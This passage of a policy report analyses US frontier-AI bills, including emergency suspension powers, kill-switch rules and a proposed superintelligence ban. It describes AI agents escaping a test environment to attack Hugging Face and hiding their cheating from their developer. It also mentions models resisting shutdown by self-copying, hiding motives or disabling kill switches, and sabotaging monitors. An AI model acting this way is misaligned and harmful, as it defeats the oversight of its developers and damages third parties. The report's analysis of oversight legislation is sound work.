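Opponents and supporters of the 2025 bill agree that it would probably lead to stricter rules. *Review* (2025), on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, called the duty to supply information, backed by fines, a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was "certain to morph" into active regulation. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by an author at MIRI, praised the bill because it would create a domestic institution that the government could build on. The bill orders a department to draft licensing requirements within a year, which supports this reading. Opponents of licensing therefore have a good reason to oppose the bill, although Congress would still have to vote before anyone needed a licence.

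A more specific objection is that the threshold, like any fixed one, would become outdated. Hawley and Blumenthal would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Most federal rules, by contrast, take effect unless Congress blocks them. Requiring approval protects small developers from a department that wants to extend its reach, but it would probably leave the threshold at 10^26 for years. The bill also doesn't specify whether to count the computation used to build an earlier model from which the new one learned. The sponsors expected the technology to change, since the department's plan must address improvements in efficiency, but the plan is only a recommendation to Congress and would not bring a dangerous model under the law in the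 meantime.

Delay is the objection that matters most to companies, which compete to release models within weeks of one another. On a plain reading, the bill would cause little delay, because a company that had supplied everything required could release its model before testing finished. But the bill does not define "participate" and sets no deadline for the department's work, so an energy secretary who decided that participation lasted until the final report could hold up a model indefinitely. The bill also provides no new money, which makes the department more likely to fall behind, whereas the Romney bill authorised $50 million. A fixed review period, like the 90 days in the Romney bill, would address most of this objection.

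Hawley and Blumenthal could also argue that companies already face delays without a statute. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the administration's approach to restricting models was "ad hoc and unpredictable" and said a rigorous process needed a statute, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Companies can plan more easily for a review with published rules than for informal requests from the White House.

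The bill is weakest on protecting model weights. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without paying to train it and strip out its safeguards. A department that held the weights of every leading American model would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The bill requires classified testing but contains no rules on how the department should store or delete what it receives. The Romney bill would have required procedures to protect sensitive information that companies submitted, as well as cybersecurity standards for developers.

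The best reply to concerns about the Energy Department holding model weights comes from the Romney group's framework, which listed the department as a possible regulator because it oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with restricted data. That is a good reason to choose it over a new agency, but storage rules would still be needed. The secretary could also avoid some of the risk by having officials inspect models on companies' own computers without taking copies, since the bill allows the department to request weights but does not require it to.

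Another objection is that nobody yet knows how to test for the dangers that worry the sponsors. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that experts can learn a lot by attacking a model but cannot say when they have tested enough to call it safe. It favors licensed private testers, arguing that they would attract investment and talent to the field. Some supporters of mandatory audits share part of this concern. Nat Purser, whose institute wants audits for all frontier developers, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

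This objection is stronger against licensing than against the 2025 bill, because officials who must approve or refuse a model need a test that can tell safe models from dangerous ones. Officials who only collect evidence can use an imperfect test and improve it, and Hawley and Blumenthal present their programme as a way to give Congress that evidence. The drawback is that officials would spend the first year learning how to test models while companies released new ones, and they could not refuse even a model that failed a test everyone trusted.

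### In committee

The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. Legisletter's tracking page *S. 2938* still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026. Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, had backed the Trump administration's plan to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025).

After the Hugging Face attack, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they argued (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The next day, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) sent senators a letter asking for mandatory, independent audits and safety standards set by the government (ARI, 2026). The 2025 bill would make audits mandatory but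 would only allow the department to recommend standards.

Ya Libnan reported that the rival bill Cruz was by then negotiating with Thune and Klobuchar would also let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products. The bill would put the testing in the Commerce Department, which Cruz's committee oversees, rather than in the Energy Department. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that those talks had stalled too by 29 September.

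The 2025 bill will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Senate with a Democratic majority and a new Commerce chair. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has named strong third-party evaluation requirements as a priority for the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Cruz told reporters that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk.

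Hawley has meanwhile put more effort into liability. In October 2026 he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. This could give the evaluation bill some of the force it lacks, because a company that released a model after the Energy Department had reported its hacking abilities would struggle to convince a court that it did not know about them. However, the liability bill covers only hacking, so a report that a model had schemed against its operators would still have no legal consequence.

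## Federal bills that would let officials halt a model

Two House bills would let a cabinet secretary halt a model, a power that Hawley and Blumenthal's bill does not grant. Members introduced both on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI published its first account of the Hugging Face attack, and both have Republican and Democratic sponsors. Neither has reached a vote of the full House.

### The FRONTIER Act

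In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. They split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The part about the most powerful models became the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Obernolte may reassure Republicans who distrust regulation. He studied AI at university, made a fortune from video games and has Trump's endorsement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

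The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This total includes the original training run and any computation a developer uses to modify an earlier model, a point Hawley and Blumenthal left open. Every developer of such a model would have to report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. These incidents include theft of a model's weights, some kinds of deception by a model and "loss of control", which the bill does not define.

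Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and send the department regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would need a government-licensed verification organisation to assess them at least every six months.

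A large developer would have to follow its own framework or face a fine of up to $1 million a day, so any promise in it to stop at some level of danger would become enforceable. The company could still rewrite the promise and publish its reasons up to 30 days later, although a new under secretary for AI security would set minimum requirements.

The verification organisation would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it estimated the benefits at $200 billion and the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe at 1%, the model would pass, because the expected loss would be only $100 billion. Many people would not accept a 1% chance of a disaster on that scale, whatever the benefits. A company whose model failed would have to describe what it had done or intended to do about the problem, but the bill itself sets no penalty for leaving the problem unfixed, and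 officials would need an emergency order to stop the model.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. The sponsors' copy carries a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, though much of the press coverage treated the bill as a response to OpenAI's admission.

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing at market prices to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Within 90 days of enactment, the homeland security secretary would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities,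 or moving services that depend on it to an earlier version. These matter because a sudden shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident.

A kill switch may not work on the models that most need one. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that advanced models can resist being turned off by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that researchers have caught models trying all three. A company cannot shut down a copy on someone else's servers. The bill would also probably not cover a company that only published its model's weights, since it applies to models that companies provide through a hosted service or something similar.

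### The two emergency powers

Both bills would create an emergency suspension power, like the one the House of Lords amendments would give a British minister, but the two bills differ on almost every detail.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary, after consulting the under secretary for AI security | Homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
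| Grounds | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" that has already occurred |
| What the official can halt | Development, release or internal use | Running the system and access to it |
| How long an order lasts | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No time limit |
| First appeal | Hearing in the Commerce Department | Petition to the same secretary within 48 hours |
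| Court | Federal district court in Washington, once an order is final | Federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order |
| Penalty for disobeying | Up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if wilful | Up to $20 million a day |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could act before anyone was hurt. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving someone help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

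The Kill Switch Act lets the secretary issue an order only after an incident. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the power as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill does not allow an order based on a forecast. However, some of the incidents it lists involve no harm, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The secretary's response must be proportionate.

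An order under the FRONTIER Act would start as provisional, which requires only a preliminary judgement. If the secretary serves it on day 0, the company has until day 10 to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide the appeal within 30 days of the request, so by day 40 at the latest. The halt ends on day 45 unless the secretary has issued a final order with written findings. A final order issued that day would last until day 135, and renewing it would require new findings. Courts could not review the provisional order before a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose six weeks of work on a model to a mistaken order, which is a long time in this industry, but a court hearing before any halt could take longer than the emergency.

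The Kill Switch Act gives companies faster access to a court but less protection overall. The secretary has five days to answer a petition, and a petition not answered by then counts as refused. The order stays in force during the appeal and has no end date, so a company could remain shut down long after fixing the problem unless the secretary lifted the order or the court intervened.

The bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised restrictions like those Democratic senators complained about in August. But another law could authorise such a restriction only if it expressly referred to that procedure, and the Kill Switch Act does not. If Congress passed both bills as written, a company could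 argue that a shutdown order from Homeland Security was unenforceable.

### How the bills would have applied to the Hugging Face attack

This example assumes that both bills were fully in force by June 2026 and that OpenAI's models were large enough to be covered. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents, and staff let the evaluation continue. If the alert gave OpenAI good reason to believe it had lost control of a model, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report by 30 June, eight days before the core of the attack began. OpenAI could have answered that agents reaching the internet without permission did not amount to a loss of control, and the bill does not define the term. If the reporting period had started only on 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, the report would have been due on 23 July, ten days after the attack peaked and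 two days after OpenAI told the public.

A commerce secretary who received the earlier report could have suspended internal use of the unreleased model that led the attack, but only after judging that the model posed a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The test is about what a model might do next. Although nobody has suggested that the damage to Hugging Face came close to that threshold, the secretary could have reasoned that agents able to escape a closed environment could also attack a hospital network. OpenAI would have disputed this, but the order would have taken effect first.

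The Kill Switch Act would also have been hard to apply to this case. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) noted that the attack happened while OpenAI was testing its models internally. The government could reply that a red-team test must take place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. OpenAI could then point to "other structured testing", which has no such condition. It could also argue that the bill does not cover a model it had never offered to anyone.

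Even if the government won both arguments, the report would not have been due until 12 July if OpenAI became aware of the incident on 27 June, in the middle of the attack's peak, or until 4 August if it became aware on 20 July. A shutdown would have stopped agents running on OpenAI's computers but not removed any code they had left on Hugging Face's servers. The testing exclusion would be easy to fix by limiting it to conduct that stays inside the test. As written, the bill may not cover the incident that is its sponsors' best example of why the country needs a kill switch.

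### Pre-emption and Trahan's rewrite

For three years, the June draft would have pre-empted (overridden) state laws on how companies develop models. The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption is narrower but has no time limit. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists recent laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The audit provision also covers requirements to obtain approval before training or releasing a model, so it would probably prevent states from licensing frontier models.

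Lieu and the other co-chairs of a House commission on AI said that the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Brad Carson, the president of ARI, called state lawmakers a backstop that had protected families while Congress stalled (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the provision in court to strike down state measures (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

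Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argues that companies need one national approach and that inconsistent state rules cost smaller businesses the most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This argument is reasonable for rules on chatbots or age checks but much weaker for the FRONTIER Act, because small businesses do not train models with 10^26 operations. CCIA has also estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

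On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a rewritten bill that would override only state laws less protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cited a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

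A federal minimum would answer the states' main objection, but someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. For example, a state might give developers 15 days to report an incident but require them to make the report public. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours but keep it confidential. The companies would probably take such questions to court.

The rewrite also changes the bill's politics. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. From January, Trahan will be in the House majority and won't need Obernolte as much to get a hearing, but she may need more help from him to win over Republican senators and a president whose administration wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

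### The Senate talks and the House caucus

Klobuchar said on 30 July that she and Thune would advance an AI bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*, 2026). Sources later said that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic largely motivated the bill (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026). His warnings may have added urgency, but Klobuchar had already announced the plan.

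The senators have not published the bill's text, and it is unclear what would happen to a company that could not convince the commerce secretary that its precautions were reasonable. That consequence would determine whether the bill came close to licensing or only required disclosure and inspections. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the deal on hold. Anthropic has called for slower development, but neither side has publicly explained why the company objects.

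In the House, ten members have written to their leaders asking them to speed up AI bills. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus could do more than the letter, because Moran, the Republican sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, co-chairs it with Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer. The caucus plans to look into incidents through members' contacts in industry and the intelligence services, which might have helped in July, when Congress relied largely on OpenAI's own account.

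Lieu said in August that his bill had to pass in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He now plans to push it in the new Congress.

### If the official does not want to act

Both bills allow the secretary to issue an order but do not require it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The secretary would have no deadline for responding and would not have to explain a refusal. Congress would receive a copy of every order but would not be notified when the secretary decided against issuing one. Courts would be unlikely to review a refusal, because the Supreme Court held in Heckler v. Chaney (1985) that they should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action.

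The Trump administration's record suggests that its officials would be reluctant to halt a model. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers, a much milder measure than a shutdown power. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions on chip exports. But the administration has restricted some models without a statute, so it may still act against a particular model despite opposing regulation.

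A secretary might also be too eager to halt a model. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in 2026 after questioning how the military used its AI, and a company in that position might fear a shutdown order issued as punishment. The FRONTIER Act's written findings, hearings and expiry dates offer some protection against this, but they would not make a reluctant secretary act.

A suspension power is a binding limit only when an official uses it. Until then, a developer can legally do everything it could do before. The power may still deter some dangerous projects, because a company could not be sure that the next secretary would also leave it unused. How strong this deterrent would be is uncertain, but it would be weakest under a president who had promised not to interfere.

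Other parts of the bills depend less on the secretary's attitude. The Kill Switch Act obliges the secretary to require that companies be able to shut their models down, and a court can order an official to issue an overdue rule. State attorneys general who opted in could sue developers that broke the FRONTIER Act's reporting and audit rules, even if the federal government did not. But only the US attorney general, another presidential appointee, could enforce an emergency order.

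Congress could reverse the default, so that a verification organisation's finding of imminent catastrophic risk would halt a model for a short period unless the secretary cancelled the halt in writing. The drawback is that a private organisation hired by the developer it assesses would be able to halt a product worth billions of dollars, and an organisation that did so might struggle to find new clients.

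## The Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban the development of superintelligence and require companies to stop developing advanced AI until a new federal department had written rules for it. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would allow development by default. Sanders and Casar announced the plan on 3 September 2026 and published the bill on 23 September, when Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493. Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders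 floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

### From data centres to models

On 25 March 2026, Sanders introduced an earlier bill to slow AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without similar protections.

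Much of the public's unease about data centres is environmental. A poll cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Sanders was also worried about catastrophe. According to *Section by Section* (2026), the bill's findings begin with Elon Musk comparing AI to "summoning the demon" and Dario Amodei predicting "almost unimaginable power". Sanders argued in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* that a moratorium would give the country time to make AI safe.

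A construction freeze is easy to enforce because an inspector can see a building site and does not have to judge how intelligent a model is. But companies could still train models in existing data centres, and better training methods would let them build stronger models with the same chips. The moratorium would not have restricted the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July.

By September Sanders wanted to regulate the models directly. The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quoted messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another, including "We should obey collective". It also said that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. The senator's office said the bill would hold the companies to those promises.

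### The pause, approvals and penalties

The pause would cover "advanced" AI, which generally means a system trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The head of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the bill's threshold every year. The 100,000-chip cluster described earlier, running at a third of its peak rate, would reach 10^25 operations in three and a half days. Some models from 2024 already exceeded that amount, so the pause would affect developers well behind the leaders.

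Until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (train further on a smaller set of examples) a covered system, or deploy one that was not already public. Existing products could apparently stay in service, but their developers could not improve them. That creates a safety problem. As The Standard describes the pause, a company that found its chatbot helping people design weapons could not retrain it to refuse, and would have to add filters around the model or withdraw it.

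The bill's pause would last until a department is "fully staffed", so it has no fixed end. A president who opposed the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, but that would hurt the industry he wanted to protect. He would more likely fill the posts quickly and appoint a secretary who wrote weak rules. The bill therefore guards against an official who does nothing, which is a problem for the emergency-power bills, but not against one who approves everything.

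After the pause, a company would submit a plan before developing an advanced system and obtain final approval before releasing one, Roll Call reported. Altman suggested something similar to senators in 2023. The department would monitor systems for as long as they exist. It could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

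Under the bill, company decision-makers and individuals unconnected to any company could go to prison for up to 20 years for recklessly breaking certain rules. Other people could be banned from working in the industry for ten years. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", a legal action that, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, forces it to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets linked to the violation.

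These penalties, which include dissolution, would deter a rich company more than the fines in other bills, since a developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can pay $1 million a day and stay in business. But prosecutors might hesitate to dissolve a company whose models are used in hospitals and banks. The recklessness standard would make prison a more credible threat, because a prosecutor would only have to prove that an executive ignored a serious risk of building superintelligence, not that the executive intended to build it.

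The bill would also make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls. The new department would pursue this with the State Department. But a statute cannot make a president negotiate seriously, and Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". He was also renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in government documents, and Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* concluded that he did not know the term already had a specific meaning.

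### How the definition changed

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, a term its sponsors defined more narrowly in the bill than in their announcement. Their summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also included systems that someone could easily modify to have such abilities, and systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government.

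The sponsors' 23 September release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The Standard's account of the bill closely matches this wording. Equalling human performance is no longer enough, and "most" is a stricter test than "a broad range". The release also omits "undermining", which could have covered a program that flooded social media with false stories about an election.

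Suppose officials test a model on 50 kinds of mental work, and it outperforms a typical adult in 40, a typical professional in 22 and the leading specialist in three. Under the 3 September wording, the model is illegal if it is compared with typical adults and probably illegal if it is compared with professionals, since 22 fields are arguably a broad range. The 23 September wording bans a model only if it outperforms people in at least 26 of the 50 fields, so this model is still illegal if it is compared with typical adults but legal if it is compared with professionals or specialists.

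The same model can therefore be legal or illegal depending on which humans the law refers to, and neither version of the definition specifies this. Whoever chose the 50 fields could also change the result, for example by counting ten branches of mathematics separately or as one. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* makes the similar objection that computers have beaten people at particular tasks for decades, and regulators would have to decide when improvement across many tasks becomes unacceptable.

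The best models of late 2026 probably already qualified under the 3 September wording. They write, translate, program and answer examination questions at least as well as most adults, a broad range of tasks on any ordinary reading. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could qualify as artificial general intelligence, Axios reported. If he was right, the sponsors' definition covered a product that went on sale that morning or within days. Brockman had a commercial reason to make the claim, and others dispute it, but a company that advertised its model as equal to humans would have trouble persuading a court otherwise.

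The later wording gives developers a much better defence. A prosecutor could still argue that Astra exceeds a typical adult in most fields, but the argument would probably fail if the court compared the model with experts in each field. Existing models also have uneven abilities, so a system that outperforms most lawyers on a written exam may still make mistakes that a junior colleague would avoid in a long project. It is unclear whether a court should judge a model by the exam or the project.

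Casar sometimes explains the ban without mentioning human-level ability. In Grabien's interview clip *Dem Rep. Casar*, he described superintelligence as AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off. This definition is closer to what worries the bill's supporters, and it would not cover a highly capable model that reliably obeyed its operators. But it is a poor test for a law meant to prevent such systems, because the surest way to learn that a system can't be turned off is to build it and fail to turn it off. The British bill to ban superintelligence uses a different definition.

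### Systems already in use

Crowell & Moring, a law firm, gives yet another description of the definition. It says the bill defines superintelligence by a list of abilities that includes speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without permission and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. These abilities resemble the "superintelligence precursor characteristics" that Roll Call says are covered by an additional ban. Roll Call's examples are the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify one's own functions. The law firm seems to have merged superintelligence with its precursors. A business that relied on the firm's account would misread the definition, but would be right to expect restrictions on systems with these abilities.

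The ban on precursors would affect companies sooner than the ban on superintelligence, because a system can qualify as a precursor without exceeding humans in most fields. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects on this basis, arguing that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This argument is supported by the sponsors' release, in which they warn that models can already get around restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. OpenAI's agents also tried to hide their cheating from the company during the Hugging Face attack.

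The department's definitions would determine how many existing products the ban covers. Any chatbot can write a false sentence, so a rule against the capacity to "deceive humans" could cover all of them or only those that mislead their own operators. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a developer might be able to keep a model on the market by changing it. But a model trained to refuse a request may still have the knowledge needed to fulfill it, and the skill that lets a model break into a network also lets it find security flaws for the network's owner.

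Casar could fairly answer that a model able to attack a hospital should not be on sale, however many people use it. In that case, Reason has identified a disagreement about whether existing models are too dangerous, rather than a drafting mistake. Better wording would not settle that disagreement, but companies would know in advance which products were illegal.

### Other objections and the sponsors' replies

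Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF, said in a statement (ITIF, 2026) that banning advances in AI would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research, productivity and lower costs for families. This misdescribes the permanent ban, which would let companies keep improving AI up to some limit. The objection is stronger against the pause, during which nobody could train a new model above the threshold, even for drug research. Casar has said that he is excited about AI's potential for medicine. The sponsors argue that a delay of unknown length is worth accepting to avoid a disaster, which Sanders compares in scale to Chernobyl or a global pandemic.

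Sanders has conceded that the experts' fears of disaster may be "misplaced", but argued that Congress should act on them anyway. When reporters raised the charge of alarmism, he said he would rather be called an alarmist than a father or grandfather "asleep at the wheel". This is a reasonable way to think about a small chance of an enormous loss, but it does not show that a ban is better than a less drastic precaution. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban, saying that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

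Some people in the technology industry told Casar that they opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Sanders responds by citing the nuclear treaty Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison supports the part of the bill that would seek international agreements, but Reagan's treaty limited both countries at once, whereas the bill would restrict American companies even without an agreement with China.

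### Khanna, El-Sayed and Amodei

Ro Khanna co-sponsored the bill and is planning one of his own, the Human Control Over AI Act. According to Crowell & Moring, it would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until a set of federal safeguards was in place. Casar says his bill targets recursive self-improvement too, but Khanna would make it the main test. Officials could then examine how a company builds its models, including who sets the research goals and who checks the changes, rather than how the models compare with people. The phrase "capable of" weakens this advantage, because a model might be able to improve its successor even if its developer never let it, so officials would still have to measure an ability.

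Khanna's bill would also create an offence of "crimes against humanity" for deploying a model that destroys civilian populations. Prosecutors could use it only after a massacre, so it would probably add little deterrence. His penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards could be more useful, because they would give an engineer a strong reason to refuse a manager's order.

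Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat whom Michigan elected to the Senate in November, has published a framework to get AI "Under Control" that builds on the Sanders and Casar bill. He would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, require companies to report breaches and set up an independent safety agency. An independent agency is normally harder for a president to steer than a cabinet department, though how much harder depends on whether the courts let Congress protect the agency's leaders from dismissal. El-Sayed's plan is not yet a bill, so he does not have to specify how much human involvement would make self-improvement legal.

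On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation that goes further than most industry proposals but does not include a ban. According to Common Dreams, its main elements are risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, independent tests, and government authority to block unsafe models. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Amodei added that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He still regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build the technology first and that companies can build it safely.

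Casar replied that "Blog posts are nice" but "Laws are better". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answered more fully, arguing that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so case-by-case approval would let companies continue dangerous work with official endorsement. Their argument also applies to Sanders and Casar's department, which would review models one at a time once the pause ended. The ban would not solve this problem, because the department would still have to recognise a superintelligent system, preferably before it was finished.

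The two plans differ more in what happens when officials cannot decide whether a model is safe. Amodei's regulator might have no grounds to block it. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the company would need approval, so the model would stay in the laboratory. That would protect the public from an unrecognised danger but also keep many harmless models off the market.

### Supporters and the plan for January

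Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, was among the bill's original House backers. Some employees of the companies it would restrict also support it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that nobody should gamble on the result. Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, who stressed that he was not speaking for his employer, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path.

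Such endorsements carry weight because the people who give them know the technology and may damage their careers by speaking out, but they do not speak for their laboratories. Scholz also said that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", whereas the bill's prohibition is permanent. OpenAI has instead described an approach in which developers would raise limits on intelligence gradually as safety methods improved. If those methods succeeded, a permanent ban would forbid even a system that everyone agreed was safe, unless Congress changed the law.

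The bill was still in committee in November and will expire with this Congress. Sanders has since called AI a "national emergency" in a speech, and he intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Casar wants it to be a top priority for the Democratic majority, and Ansari has called for a pause, regulation and a superintelligence ban to lead the party's agenda from "day 1". In the new Congress, Democrats will control the committees that received the bill, so it has a realistic chance of a hearing, although Trump could veto anything that passed.

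## What survived when state legislators passed frontier AI laws

Congress has not voted on any of the federal bills described so far, but California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws since September 2025. Legislators in California and New York first passed bills that would have stopped companies from releasing models that were too dangerous. Both governors rejected that restriction, and the enacted laws mostly require companies to publish and report information.

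### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

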